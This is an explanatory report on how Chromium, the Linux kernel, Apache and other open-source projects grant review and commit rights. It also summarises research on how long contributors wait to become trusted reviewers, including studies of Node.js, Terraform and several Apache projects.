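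The requirement to understand the code protects the two-committer rule. When a committer writes a change, Chromium counts that person as one of its two human reviewers. If they submit an AI tool's work without reading it properly, only one person has reviewed the change. Reviewers may struggle to detect this, since an author can ask the tool to explain the code before answering questions about it.

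Google uses its Gemini models to find, prioritise and patch security flaws in Chrome, according to its *Stronger with every update* (2026). One flaw found this way had been in the code for more than 13 years and could have let a compromised website process read files on the user's computer, according to Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026). Under Chromium's review rules, the candidate patches these tools write need a human committer's review and an owner's approval, like any other substantial change.

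Finding more flaws creates other work for owners. Chromium assigns them the security bugs in their part of the code and expects them to investigate and fix these within set deadlines. Owners can't opt out, and the project tells anyone who can't do this work to leave the OWNERS file. If AI tools find flaws faster than owners can handle them, some owners may give up the role just as the number of changes awaiting approval rises.

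## The Linux kernel: Reviewed-by tags and maintainer entries

Unlike Chromium, the Linux kernel has no review tool that blocks a change until the right people have approved it. A change advances when a maintainer adds it to their own copy of the source, and that decision depends heavily on whom the maintainer trusts. Contributors can build trust by reviewing other people's work and giving Reviewed-by tags. They may also get an entry in MAINTAINERS, the file that lists who looks after each part of the kernel.

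### What a Reviewed-by tag asserts

Kernel developers discussed the tag at their summit in September 2007. In the following weeks a few changes carried it, but nobody had settled what it meant. On 8 October Jonathan Corbet, who now maintains the kernel's documentation, proposed a definition, starting the mailing-list thread that Dreier joined. Corbet modelled the definition on the Developer's Certificate of Origin, a short text that contributors accept by adding a Signed-off-by line to a change, which certifies that they have the right to submit the code. A Reviewed-by line would likewise stand for a fixed set of statements.

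The result is the Reviewer's Statement of Oversight. According to the Linux kernel documentation, anyone who gives the tag makes four statements:

1. They have carried out a technical review to judge whether the change is appropriate for the kernel and ready to go in.
2. They have told the author about any problems or questions, and the author's response satisfies them.
3. They believe the change is worthwhile and know of no issue that should keep it out, even if someone could still improve it.
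4. They don't guarantee that it will achieve its purpose or work properly, unless they say so elsewhere.

A reviewer who gives a Reviewed-by tag is stating an opinion of the patch, without guaranteeing that it works. Someone who doesn't own a particular network card can therefore honestly give the tag after studying the code of its driver. A person who has run the change can add a separate Tested-by tag.

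Corbet's first draft required only that the change have no "serious" known issues. The second draft, which Corbet posted to the Dreier thread later that day, dropped the word "serious," so the requirement is now stricter. Dreier and Corbet resumed the discussion the next day to answer an objection that the second statement was too detailed, because it didn't matter how the reviewer and author had communicated. The statement was kept, so a reviewer who is still waiting for an answer can't properly give the tag.

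Another participant, Jan Engelhardt, suggested that the tag should mean a maintainer or other "important" person had looked at the change in depth. Dreier's more open version prevailed, so each maintainer decides how much weight to give a tag. In the Linux kernel documentation, the networking maintainers tell reviewers to assume that maintainers know the community and each person's level of expertise, so a beginner can comment without worrying about holding up a good change.

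To encourage people to send tags, Kicinski proposed in 2026 that the networking rules define a tag as meaning "I have reviewed this code to the best of my ability", not that the reviewer can attest that the code is correct. The rules now include this wording. It makes the tag easier to give but harder to interpret without knowing the reviewer, because an expert's best review is far more reliable than a beginner's.

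A tag can also be removed before a patch is merged. An author who substantially changes a patch should remove its tags and normally explain why. The kernel relies on the author to do this, whereas Gerrit can discard Chromium votes automatically. Maintainers may also leave out a tag they don't find useful. Ojeda (2025), in *Clarifications around Acked-by and "# Suffix" proposal*, wanted the documentation to say so, because contributors could feel unwelcome when it happened without warning.

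### How to read the MAINTAINERS file

Each entry in MAINTAINERS covers one area, from a single old driver to a whole subsystem. It consists of short lines that begin with a letter. Linux kernel documentation's *List of maintainers and how to submit kernel changes* defines the main ones:

- **M** names a person to mail changes to. The letter stands for "mail", though developers usually read it as "maintainer".
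- **R** names a designated reviewer, who should receive a copy of each change.
- **S** gives the area's status. "Supported" means that someone is paid to look after it, and "Maintained" means that someone looks after it. "Odd Fixes" means that the maintainer has little time for it. An "Orphan" has no maintainer, and "Obsolete" code has usually been replaced by something better.
- **F** lists the files and directories that the entry covers.

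An older copy of the kernel's MAINTAINERS file lists two maintainers and three designated reviewers for APEI, the code that handles hardware errors reported by a computer's firmware. A developer who changes that code can run a script, `get_maintainer.pl`, which matches the changed files to entries in MAINTAINERS and prints the people and mailing lists to contact.

Like Chromium's OWNERS files, MAINTAINERS links people to code, and developers should look for the most precise entry first in both. An owner's vote is part of an automatic check in Chromium, but a MAINTAINERS entry mainly lists contacts and doesn't give anyone the technical ability to merge a change.

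The meaning of the status line can also vary between areas of the kernel. For Ethernet card drivers, the networking maintainers reserve "Supported" for those whose backers run all the kernel's driver tests and report the results at least every 12 hours. Other drivers should use "Maintained", even if a company pays someone to maintain them. The networking maintainers don't currently treat the two groups differently.

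### How someone gets an entry

The maintainer is usually the person who wrote the code, because they know it best. A developer who contributes a new driver can propose a maintainer entry for it at the same time. An entry is a few lines of text in the kernel source, so a maintainer has to accept it as a change to the code, but there is no vote like Apache's.

According to the Linux kernel documentation, the MAINTAINERS file lists people who will actively help, so having written the code isn't enough if the author lacks the time or interest. A separate file, CREDITS, honours past work. Managers "almost never make good maintainers", because the job is more like being on call than holding a position of power. If a company pays a contractor to write a driver, the maintainer should come from the contractor. A group email address can't be a maintainer, because other developers need to build trust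 with a particular person.

Existing maintainers also recruit. In *Keeping reviews meaningful* (Sang, 2019), a mailing-list discussion among maintainers, Linus Walleij describes how he does this. He looks through the history of the affected code for people who changed it recently, then copies them into the conversation and asks for help. The history helps him distinguish contributors who run and test the hardware from those doing a general clean-up. He sometimes nudges contributors who run and test the hardware to add themselves to MAINTAINERS.

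Wolfram Sang, who maintains the code for I2C, a simple connection between chips, had recruited several driver maintainers in much the same way. Some were very active and others disappeared. After promoting them, Sang still had to check how each new maintainer reviewed.

Recruiting reviewers can be hard even though the procedure is simple. Christian Brauner said in the same discussion that people hesitated to propose themselves for an R line because it might look like boasting. Thomas Gleixner replied that maintainers did ask people, but that quite a few declined.

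### What an entry obliges people to do

A driver's maintainers are jointly responsible for reviewing every change confined to that driver, so a tag or review comments from one of them are enough. Kicinski proposed this and other written duties in July 2023 for people who maintain a small part of the kernel.

Maintainers are expected to respond within two working days in fast-moving areas such as networking and within a few weeks in slower ones. A maintainer who needs longer should still reply and say when to expect a full answer. A subsystem can contain a hundred drivers that each see little activity, so the person running it can't wait long for each reviewer.

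Maintainers also have a good deal of work besides review, some of it unexpected. They must make sure someone fixes severe bugs in their code promptly, and they should help test and guide changes when developers redesign parts of the kernel that their code depends on.

A subsystem maintainer may remove a driver maintainer who stops responding. According to the documentation, people should not see this as a punishment. An inactive maintainer wastes other people's time, because developers keep including them in discussions and the subsystem maintainer must get feedback another way. In more serious cases, subsystem maintainers may delete neglected code or refuse further code from a company that repeatedly ignores its duties.

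### How trust travels upwards with a change

Developers call a maintainer's copy of the kernel source a tree. Networking has one tree for fixes, `net`, and another for new code, `net-next`, according to the Linux kernel documentation. People who pass a change up towards Torvalds add Signed-off-by lines beneath the author's, so the finished change includes a record of its route.

Jonathan Cameron, another maintainer in the 2019 discussion, said the depth of a review depended on how much Cameron trusted the author, who had already reviewed the patch, and whether it changed core code. Cameron wouldn't check a careful author's register definitions (the numbers a driver uses to control a device) against the manufacturer's data sheet, but would check a stranger's in detail. Cameron also read new code much more superficially if one of several very good reviewers had given it a tag. Changes to core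 code always needed thorough review, ideally from more than one person, because they could have side effects elsewhere. Gleixner worked in the same way and thought many maintainers did.

A trusted reviewer can't merge a kernel change, but their Reviewed-by tag lets the maintainer spend less time on it, which increases the kernel's review capacity. If that trust is misplaced, a bug can get through because the maintainer has chosen to read the change less closely.

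Sang proposed that maintainers add a Reviewed-by tag alongside the usual Signed-off-by line when they had fully reviewed a change themselves, but not when they had relied on other reviewers. Olof Johansson saw little value in this, because the maintainer who accepts a change has to deal with the consequences either way. Gleixner agreed. Their position gives maintainers a reason to choose reviewers carefully, but people outside the exchange can't tell how many people read a change closely.

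### Is a designated reviewer different from a maintainer?

McKenney added the R line to *MAINTAINERS* in 2014, citing a discussion about how hard it was to recruit and keep reviewers. Paul Walmsley had suggested the line so that people submitting changes would know who the key reviewers were.

Some developers doubted from the start that the kernel needed a second role. Rob Herring thought that anyone trusted enough to be a designated reviewer should be a co-maintainer. Walmsley saw a difference between the roles, since maintainers set policy and reviewers only have to follow it. Cameron added that some employers might let their staff become reviewers but not maintainers.

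The argument resumed in October 2015, when Lee Jones (2015), in *MAINTAINERS*, counted 1,046 maintainers and only 22 reviewers in the file and proposed relabelling some of the maintainers as reviewers. He defined a maintainer as someone who applied changes, kept a branch of the kernel source, sent batches of work upwards and had the final say unless someone higher up overruled them. He considered it worthwhile to check changes to a driver and make sure nothing broke, but thought people who did this should be called reviewers. Jones also agreed with a complaint that most entries seemed to be "vanity entries", which people added with a new driver and then forgot.

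Krzysztof Kozlowski, who worked for Samsung, objected to losing the maintainer label on the company's drivers. Samsung used the drivers in current products and kept extending them, so its developers did more than review new changes. Javier Martinez Canillas thought maintainers and reviewers differed in how much responsibility they took. As a listed maintainer, Martinez Canillas felt obliged to answer every change to the component, but otherwise reviewed only when there was time. Jones replied that occasional reviewing was welcome but was not what an R line meant, because designated reviewers also had an obligation and should leave the file if they didn't meet it.

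Perches (2015), in *MAINTAINERS*, thought Jones was over-analysing. The file defined M as an address to send changes to, and "Maintained" to mean that someone looked after the code. Neither definition required that person to keep a branch or send work upwards.

Later documentation fits Perches's reading better. It uses the title "maintainer" for people responsible for small areas, even though most of them have no tree of their own and only review changes on a larger subsystem's mailing list. But Jones identified a distinction that matters for review capacity: some people with M lines can accept a change into a tree, while others can only recommend it. A count of M lines includes both groups and, if Jones was right about vanity entries, also people who do neither.

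### Do bare tags mean anything?

Sang's main concern in 2019 was that most reviews in the areas Sang worked on consisted of a Reviewed-by tag and nothing else. Sang proposed that reviewers add a short description of what they had and hadn't checked, such as a note that the I2C part of a change was right but they couldn't judge the rest. Sang also proposed that reviewers use the weaker Acked-by tag for trivial changes and that maintainers politely challenge reviews that fell short.

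Leon Romanovsky expected the extra work to reduce the number of reviews without improving them. He argued that maintainers already distrusted tags from one-time contributors and would distrust their descriptions too. Sang answered that the description wasn't meant as proof of effort. He trusted Walleij's knowledge of one area completely, but couldn't know from a tag alone whether Walleij had also had time to check the locking, which stops two parts of the kernel from altering the same data at once. If three reviewers gave tags without descriptions, they might have covered the whole change between them, or they might all have skipped the same part.

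Jan Kara agreed that reviewers should mention parts they weren't confident about, but said that maintainers could ask for this but not enforce it, and that people tend to underestimate how much they don't know. Even a sincere description could be wrong, so the maintainer would still have to judge the reviewer. Kara gave the example of Ted Ts'o, who maintains the ext4 file system and tended to ignore empty Reviewed-by tags from people who hadn't yet earned credit by finding bugs while reviewing.

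This standard is hard to meet, because a reviewer who reads only sound changes has no bugs to find. But it rewards finding bugs, which a stranger can't easily fake. Ts'o said he had been "yelled at" for a similar policy on Acked-by tags because it didn't follow the documented process.

Other participants pointed out that a lot of real review goes untagged. Geert Uytterhoeven admitted to reading many changes quickly and not replying when nothing looked wrong. Mark Brown added that reporting a problem is much easier than stating confidently that a change is fine. Both a missing tag and a bare one are therefore weak evidence of how closely anyone reviewed a change.

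Ts'o wanted to define Acked-by as a tag from the maintainer or reviewer of the code concerned, and Walmsley suggested that "reviewer" should mean someone with an R line. Kara called this unnecessary bureaucracy that would discourage outsiders, whose reviews had some value even if less thorough. Jiri Kosina accepted that some people gave tags just to see their names in the kernel's history, but didn't think a "MAINTAINERS club" would attract more reviewers. Gleixner said R lines only ensured that certain people received copies.

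The thread produced no new rule. Gleixner argued that more tags would merely "create the illusion" of an objective measure, and Sang agreed that they wouldn't help much. But Sang's central idea has since become official advice. In October 2023, Jakub Kicinski proposed guidance that plain English reviews are more informative and worth writing even alongside a tag, and the Linux kernel's guide to reviewing now includes it. The suggested wording, in which reviewers list the aspects they looked at, is very close to Sang's. In 2025, Ojeda also proposed a standard way to add a short note after an Acked-by tag, which can show that the tag covers only part of a change.

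The advice remains voluntary, so Romanovsky's fear of losing reviewers hasn't really been tested. Describing what a review covered seems most useful when the maintainer already knows the reviewer and is unsure which parts they checked. A description from a stranger does little to resolve the larger doubt about whether the reviewer is competent.

### Shared commit rights in the graphics subsystem

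In most of the kernel, only maintainers can commit changes. But in the graphics subsystem, DRM (Direct Rendering Manager), three trees have a large pool of committers: `drm-misc`, which holds shared code and many smaller drivers, and `drm-intel` and `drm-xe`, which hold drivers for Intel graphics hardware.

The Intel maintainers originally gave out commit rights case by case. In *doc*, a proposal for written rules, Nikula (2018) admitted that they had done so "without transparency, consistency, or fairness" and said that pressure to add more committers had made this untenable. A month later, Vetter (2018) added criteria for `drm-misc` in *drm-misc.rst*. These criteria count regular work elsewhere in the kernel or on other open-source graphics software, because several earlier committers had come from related areas.

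According to *Commit Access*, the maintainers grant commit rights to anyone who asks and meets the criteria:

| | `drm-misc` | `drm-intel` and `drm-xe` |
|---|---|---|
| Changes already merged | About 5–10, all non-trivial | At least 25, mostly non-trivial |
| Reviews of other people's merged changes | Encouraged but not required | At least 25, mostly of non-trivial changes |
| Recent activity | No set period | Some commits or reviews in the past year |
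| Future work | Regular contributions expected | Regular contributions expected |

Candidates must also take part in discussions of their work and agree to the project's rules. Someone who wrote one suitable change and reviewed another each week would reach both Intel thresholds in about six months. The reviewing requirement is meant to ensure committers can tell how much review a change needs and when to consult a specialist.

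The biggest difference from Apache is that contributors apply for the role and can see in advance what will qualify them, instead of waiting for an insider to notice them. Maintainers and committers should still encourage people to apply, because junior contributors often underestimate their skills.

Before committers merge their own work, *drm-misc Committer Guidelines* requires that somebody has reviewed or at least acknowledged each change, and that no objection or conflicting feedback remains open. Maintainers still coordinate with other subsystems and send batches of changes to the maintainers of the whole graphics subsystem, according to *drm-misc Maintainer Guidelines*. *drm Maintainer Guidelines* lists warning signs that those maintainers look for, including changes that nobody reviewed and changes that touch code outside the sender's area.

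As in many Apache projects, people who become inactive may lose access but keep their record. Maintainers may withdraw commit rights after a year without commits or reviews, and they restore those rights when the person returns.

### The three systems compared

The table leaves out local variants such as the graphics subsystem's commit rights.

| | Apache | Chromium | Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
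| Who decides? | The project management committee, by vote | Three committers vouch for a new committer; existing owners agree on a new owner | The maintainer who accepts the new MAINTAINERS entry |
| What evidence counts? | Sustained contributions of many kinds, and temperament | For committers, trust in their intentions; for owners, substantial recent work in the directory | Usually having written the code and being known on the mailing list |
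| How much code does the authority cover? | The whole project | For committers, review anywhere; for owners, their directory and those inside it | The files in the entry |
| What does an approval do? | A committer can merge the change | An owner's vote meets a compulsory requirement | A tag advises; a maintainer with a tree can accept the change and pass it upwards |
| How does the role lapse? | Usually it doesn't, though an inactive account may lose access | Committers may lose access after a year of inactivity; a script removes owners inactive for several quarters | A subsystem maintainer may remove an inactive person |

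The kernel can promote people fastest at the lowest level, where a developer can write a driver and become its maintainer in the same release, with no vote, minimum period or required number of reviews. The risk is limited because a subsystem maintainer usually still has to accept every change to that driver. An Apache committer can merge changes anywhere in the project from the first day, so the committee choosing committers has more reason to wait for evidence. Chromium takes a middle course, admitting committers mainly on trust and asking only owners for a record of relevant work.

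Promoting people quickly at the lowest level of the hierarchy adds less review capacity than it appears to. Suppose a subsystem maintainer has ten hours a week and needs 30 minutes to read an average change, or five minutes if a trusted driver maintainer has already reviewed it. Trusted reviews can then raise the maintainer's limit from 20 changes a week to 120. Once every change has a trusted review, adding reviewers doesn't raise the limit further, but adding a second person with the same hours and the power to accept changes would double it to 240.

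That second promotion takes longer to arrange, and a mistake is riskier. The kernel's written advice on choosing maintainers mostly covers small areas, and promotion to running a subsystem appears to depend on the people who already run it. Shared commit rights can also raise the limit. The graphics maintainers let more people accept changes, using criteria a contributor could meet within months, and rely on compulsory review and later checks to catch some of the mistakes a less experienced committer might make.

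## How long it takes to become a trusted reviewer

Contributors often wait longer than a project's minimum, such as Airflow's three months, to become trusted reviewers, and most never do. Researchers study these waits with survival analysis, a set of statistical methods that doctors also use to study how long patients live after treatment.

### Counting people who are still waiting

The hazard rate is the chance that a contributor who isn't yet a trusted reviewer becomes one in the next period. Suppose 500 contributors reach their sixth month without being promoted, and the project promotes two of them that month. The hazard rate for the sixth month is 2 ÷ 500, or 0.4%.

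Researchers have to stop collecting data before they know who will eventually be promoted. Someone who joined last month might become a committer next year, so statisticians call that person's record "censored". Leaving out censored records would make promotion look far too common, and treating them as failures would make it look too rare. Survival analysis instead counts each person for as long as researchers could observe them.

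Suppose 100 people join a project, which promotes four of them in their first six months. Another 36 joined only six months before the data end, so they drop out of the calculation after their first six months. Of the remaining 60, the project promotes three in their second six months. The hazard rate is 4% for the first half-year and 5% for the second, so the chance of promotion within a year is 1 − 0.96 × 0.95, or 8.8%. Statisticians call this the Kaplan-Meier method. Dividing the seven promotions by all 100 people would give 7%.

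Many studies also give a median wait, but only for contributors who were promoted. Suppose one project promotes half its contributors, with a median wait of a year, while another promotes one in a hundred, with a median wait of three months. Someone who wants to become a reviewer would have a better chance at the first project, even though the second looks faster.

### Node.js and Terraform

Tan and colleagues started with the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub and kept 734 after removing copies, abandoned projects and collections that weren't software. Only 43 of these explained how to become a committer. An outsider's chance of promotion was under 2% in the typical project, and it was much the same whether or not the project explained the process. Publishing the rules doesn't seem to make promotion more common, though it may make it easier to understand.

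The study then followed Node.js and Terraform month by month. Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, is led by its community, while the company HashiCorp leads Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud servers and other infrastructure.

| | Node.js | Terraform |
|---|---|---|
| People who started without commit rights | 2,666 | 975 |
| People who gained them by October 2022 | 125 (4.7%) | 98 (10.1%) |
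| Median wait among those who gained them | 5 months | 10 months |
| Hazard rate over time | Falls gradually | Falls sharply in the first ten months |

Contributors who won promotion waited half as long at Node.js as at Terraform, but Terraform contributors were twice as likely to be promoted. Both projects promoted a much larger share of outsiders than usual. Tan and colleagues chose them partly because survival analysis needs many promotions, so the two projects' percentages shouldn't be taken as typical of large projects.

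The wait starts with a person's first visible activity, which may be only a comment, and ends when Git first records them as the committer of a change. It therefore includes any gap between receiving commit rights and using them. For Node.js, Tan and colleagues compared 62 promotions with the project's own list of committers and confirmed 57. For Terraform, they confirmed 79 of 98 promotions, found five with the wrong date and couldn't verify the other 14. The dates are good enough for a median, but individual waits may be wrong.

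To find out who gets promoted, they fitted a model in which a person's hazard rate in a given month is

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + …)

Here *h*₀(*t*) is the baseline promotion rate for someone who has been with the project for *t* months. Each *x* is a fact about the person or project, such as how many changes the person has reviewed, and each β measures how strongly that fact is linked to promotion. A hazard ratio, exp(β), of 1.71 means that a one-unit increase in *x* goes with a 71% higher chance of promotion that month, if everything else in the model stays the same.

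| | Hazard ratio, Node.js | Hazard ratio, Terraform |
|---|---|---|
| Merge ratio: the share of a person's proposed changes that the project accepted | 1.71 | 1.89 |
| Commits written | 1.31 | 1.39 |
| Changes reviewed | 1.18 | 1.29 |
| Working for a company | No clear effect | 1.70 |
| Number of developers in the project | 0.23 | 0.19 |

The units differ from row to row, so a larger ratio doesn't prove that a factor matters more. But it makes sense that projects promoted people whose changes they usually accepted and who already reviewed other people's work. Reviewing also ranks almost as high as writing code in the 43 written policies.

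Other results fit the written policies less well. Many projects say they want committers who help newcomers, but Tan and colleagues found no clear link between helping newcomers and promotion at Node.js. People who had posted more offensive comments there were more likely to be promoted. Tan and colleagues suggest that blunt people may also be persistent experts. The final model didn't include a person's total number of comments, so the result may also reflect very active people posting more comments of every kind.

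The number of developers had a strong negative effect in both projects. Tan and colleagues attribute this to competition and to the many contributors who don't want commit rights. The same effect could appear even if nobody who wants the role has to wait longer. If a project promotes ten people a year and its number of contributors doubles because more people send one small fix and leave, the average contributor's chance of promotion halves.

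Hazard ratios are also a better guide to a contributor's chances of gaining commit rights than to how long it will take. If 0.1% of waiting contributors gain commit rights each month, about 2.4% will have them after two years, with a median wait of about a year. Doubling the monthly rate to 0.2% raises that share to about 4.7%, but the median wait is still about a year. So a contributor with a high merge ratio is more likely to gain commit rights, but won't necessarily get them sooner than others who succeed.

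### Does the chance of promotion rise before it falls?

An older study, *Open Borders?* (Bird, Gourley and colleagues, 2007), followed people who joined the mailing lists of the Apache web server, the database Postgres and the programming language Python. The hazard rate rose at first, peaked and then fell, whereas at Node.js and Terraform it fell from the start.

Tan and colleagues conclude that leading projects now expect newcomers to arrive with strong technical skills and give them few chances to develop those skills gradually. That may be right, but a falling hazard rate is weak evidence for it, because the rate can fall even when no individual contributor's prospects get worse.

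Suppose 1,000 people join a project. Of these, 100 are committed contributors who each have a 10% chance of promotion every month, and the other 900 will never be promoted. In the first month the project promotes ten people, so the hazard rate is 1%. After a year, about 28 committed contributors are still waiting, among 928 people in all. The project promotes about three of them in the next month, so the hazard rate is 0.3%. Each committed contributor still has a 10% chance, but the hazard rate has fallen because people who will never be promoted now make up 97% of those waiting, up from 90% at the start.

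Real data have this problem too. Tan and colleagues kept every unpromoted person in the calculation until October 2022, including people who had commented once and left years earlier. This probably explains much of the later fall.

The paper doesn't explain why the hazard rate rose at first in the older projects but not in the newer ones. One would expect a rise if newcomers first have to build a record, as Apache's written criteria require. At Terraform, some of the earliest promotions may have gone to people HashiCorp had hired to work on the project, who wouldn't have needed to earn strangers' trust in the same way. The higher hazard rate for company employees fits this explanation. Node.js had no clear company effect, and its hazard rate fell more gently.

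### Waiting longer at mature Apache projects

*Developer Initiation and Social Interactions in OSS* (Gharehyazie, Posnett and colleagues, 2015) studied six Apache projects: Ant, Axis2/C, Log4j, Lucene, Pluto and Solr. The data ended in March 2012 at the latest. The median time to become a committer was four months at Log4j and ranged from eight months to almost a year at the other five projects.

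On the projects' developer mailing lists, 5,816 people took part in exchanges, and 122 of them became committers after at least three months on the lists. That is 2.1%, close to the share that Tan and colleagues found on GitHub with a different method. Another 48 committers had a shorter record on the lists before their first commit, or none. Some of them were probably involved in the projects from the beginning.

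Promotion also seemed to get harder as the projects aged. Gharehyazie and colleagues split each project's participants into an earlier and a later half by when they arrived. In all six projects, later arrivals were less likely to become committers than earlier arrivals who had exchanged the same number of messages, and the difference was statistically significant in three. The difference was largest at Lucene, where a later arrival's odds were about one-fourteenth of an earlier arrival's.

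This comparison probably exaggerates the effect. It is based on whether each person ever became a committer, and people who arrived later had less time to do so before the data ended. Survival analysis would have corrected for this, but Gharehyazie and colleagues used a method that doesn't. Still, most of the projects had eight or more years of data and the typical wait was under a year, so later arrivals' shorter time is unlikely to account for a gap as large as Lucene's.

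One likely reason is that newcomers to a mature project have more code to learn. Gharehyazie and colleagues also point out that mailing lists tend to grow much faster than the number of committers, so each committer has more newcomers to keep track of.

### Becoming a "core" contributor

The largest recent study, *Do Good, Stay Longer?* (Ouf, Mohamed and Guizani, 2026), measures something different. It covers 92,721 contributors to 375 projects. About half the projects existed mainly to benefit society, for example by helping health workers track disease outbreaks, and the rest were conventional.

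Ouf and colleagues define a project's core as the smallest group of people who together wrote 80% of its commits. They recalculated the group every week and found 8,812 newcomers who had entered it. The median wait was 28 weeks, with a range of 12 weeks to six years. Using the Kaplan-Meier method, they estimate that 4.98% of contributors to conventional projects and 7.25% of contributors to the social-good projects reached the core within a year.

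The 28-week median measures how long it takes to become one of the most productive authors. It doesn't show that anyone trusted these people to approve changes. A prolific author can enter the core while somebody else merges every commit, and an excellent reviewer who writes little code may never enter it. Only 3.2% of the people who entered the core in conventional projects, and 13.4% in social-good projects, had received direct commit access first.

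The study's most surprising result concerns pace. Ouf and colleagues sorted the successful newcomers by how their activity changed on the way to the core:

| | Share of successful newcomers | Median wait, conventional projects | Median wait, social-good projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started slowly and finished intensely | 20% | 21 weeks | 21 weeks |
| Stayed at a low, steady level | 50% | 27 weeks | 24 weeks |
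| Started intensely and then slowed down | 30% | 60 weeks | 51 weeks |

They suggest that newcomers may do better if they take time to understand a project before making major contributions. They also say that their findings are correlations and don't establish a cause. There is particular reason for caution because people enter the core by writing a lot of commits, so a burst of work will often come just before entry. Someone who enters during their first big burst will look like a slow starter, because the burst falls at the end of their wait, while someone who narrowly misses entry, eases off and gets in much later will look like an intense starter.

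The timing supports this reading. Ouf and colleagues scaled every person's wait to the same length before comparing their activity. The slow starters' activity rose after about 60% of the wait, or around week 13 of 21. The intense starters' activity peaked after about 20%, or between weeks 10 and 12 of a wait of 51 to 60 weeks. Both groups may therefore have become busy after about the same number of weeks.

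The comparison also leaves out everyone who started slowly and never reached the core. When Ouf and colleagues included the unsuccessful contributors, the best predictor of reaching the core was how much code a person had changed in their first 90 days, which hardly supports holding back.

### Learning the job and waiting to be noticed

Contributors need time to become good enough to be trusted as reviewers, and then the existing reviewers need time to notice them, propose them and agree. A project can shorten the second period without lowering its standards. None of these studies can measure the two periods separately, because a repository doesn't record when somebody became good enough. Individual careers give some idea of how the two fit together.

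In August 2006, a student whom Gharehyazie and colleagues call John wrote to the mailing list of Apache Pluto, software that runs the components of web portals. He and fellow students wanted to contribute code they were developing at their university. The committers welcomed him, gave him important tasks and said they hoped he would earn commit rights in time. By March 2007 he had submitted 33 patches, and he suggested everyone might benefit if he could commit them himself. A committer encouraged him to keep contributing but told him community involvement counted at least as much as code, and that his group should hold its discussions on the public list. He became a committer in August 2007, a year after his first message.

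The five months after John's first seven were partly a real test of his ability to cooperate, not just a wait. The committers had noticed him from the start, and the reply in March didn't criticise his code. But they still wanted to see how he worked with other people, and they couldn't learn that from discussions among students at a university. If somebody had told him in August 2006 to hold those discussions on the list, he might have passed the test sooner.

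Eric Pugh's wait of almost 13 years at Solr is the extreme case of a contributor whom insiders might have invited much earlier.

Statistics from the six Apache projects also suggest that visibility matters. Gharehyazie and colleagues used participants' first three months of activity to predict who would become a committer. They tested each model on pairs made up of one future committer and one other participant. A model based mainly on how many messages each person had exchanged identified the future committer between 76% and 91% of the time, depending on the project. A model based on patches ranged from 84% at Lucene to 30% at Log4j, below the 50% expected from guessing.

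The model counted replies as well as messages sent, and committers may reply more to people who already seem promising, so the result doesn't show that sending more email gets a contributor promoted. But a contributor who gets no replies probably has a long wait, however good their patches are.

An existing reputation may also shorten the wait. Most new Apache committers became more active on the mailing list around the time of their promotion, but one group's activity hardly changed. Many in that group were already well known at Apache as authors of books or committers on other projects. At Node.js, too, people who had contributed more to related projects were more likely to gain commit rights. Such people have less to learn, and the existing committers already know something about them.

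Concentrating on one part of the code may also help contributors get promoted, for similar reasons. At Node.js, people who had modified more files were less likely to be promoted than others with the same number of commits. Tan and colleagues take this to mean that committers need to understand particular modules deeply. Ouf and colleagues found the opposite for core contributors, who tended to modify many files early on. The Node.js result is more relevant here because it concerns commit rights, but it comes from a single project and was barely statistically significant.

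Projects can also stop relying on insiders to notice people. Beam invited more committers once its management committee began discussing candidates every month. Another option is to let contributors nominate themselves, which was the most common form of nomination in the 43 policies that Tan and colleagues read. Projects run by foundations were more likely to require a sponsor. None of these studies compared how long people waited under each system, and John's case shows that asking doesn't always end the wait.

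### Does mentoring help?

Mentoring could shorten both parts of the wait, since a mentor teaches a newcomer and gets to know their work. *The Role of Mentoring and Project Characteristics for Onboarding* (Fagerholm, Guinea and colleagues, 2014) studied a programme that Facebook and Stanford University organised in 2013. About 120 students joined nine open-source projects. They met their mentors at a three-day event in California, then worked in teams from their own universities. The mentors suggested small tasks at first, explained the code and reviewed the students' changes.

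Fagerholm and colleagues studied four of the projects closely over 16 weeks, comparing the students with a random sample of ordinary newcomers. Each newcomer's 16 weeks began one week before their first commit.

| Project | Commits by mentored students | Commits by other newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Kotlin KJ2K | 11 | 5 |
| Phabricator | 26 | 11 |
| Ruby on Rails | 40 | 17 |
| Socket.IO | 21 | 9 |
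| Total | 98 | 42 |

The students were more active from the beginning, and the difference in weekly commits was statistically significant. Fagerholm and colleagues describe the students' output as about three times as large, but their totals give a ratio of 2.3.

Mentoring may not fully explain the students' results. Their universities selected them, and they took part as coursework and had teammates, whereas an ordinary newcomer may have wanted only to fix one bug. Fagerholm and colleagues also removed each project's most active developers before drawing the comparison sample, so it couldn't include the newcomers who had gone on to do the most.

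The study also did not measure promotion. Each project had two teams of four to eight students, so if every team was full, 98 commits works out at between 1.5 and three per student. Commit rights to the kernel's `drm-misc` tree require about five to ten merged changes, and most of these students would have had far fewer. The study therefore supports the modest claim that a programme with mentors gets people contributing sooner. It is still unknown whether they become trusted reviewers sooner, or at all.

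Mentoring takes time from people who already have little to spare. Fagerholm and colleagues observed that it took a lot of time and effort, and they suggest limiting how long it lasts and offering mentors something in return, such as help with neglected tasks. Suppose a mentor spends two hours a week with one newcomer for 16 weeks, or 32 hours. If the newcomer becomes a reviewer who gives two hours a week, the project gets that time back in another 16 weeks. But if only one newcomer in ten becomes a reviewer, mentors spend 320 hours for each new reviewer, and the project needs about three years to get that time back.

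Mentoring is therefore a better use of time when a newcomer has already shown signs of staying. Chromium's shadow reviews, for example, train people who are already preparing to become owners. A programme for complete beginners may be worthwhile for other reasons, but it's an inefficient way to find reviewers.

### A reasonable estimate

Contributors who do gain commit rights in a large, established project typically wait between five months and a year. Node.js is at the bottom of this range, and Terraform and most of the Apache projects are in the upper half.

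An older GitHub study gives a similar figure. In *Three Metrics to Explore the Openness of GitHub projects*, Cosentino, Cánovas Izquierdo and Cabot (2014) calculated each project's average wait for promotion and found a median of 148 days across the projects that had promoted anyone. The middle half of the projects fell between 75 and 225 days, while the search engine Elasticsearch took 414. This evidence is weaker, and the paper was rejected by the conference they submitted it to. They also inferred promotion from actions such as closing an issue. GitHub lets people close issues they opened themselves, so some of the calculated waits may be too short.

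The range covers the typical successful contributor, and many people wait much longer. It also measures only the time to gain commit rights, and some projects have further promotions after that. A Chromium contributor who became a committer after five months would need at least three more months to become an owner. The range also doesn't apply to the Linux kernel, where the author of a new driver may become its maintainer in the same release.

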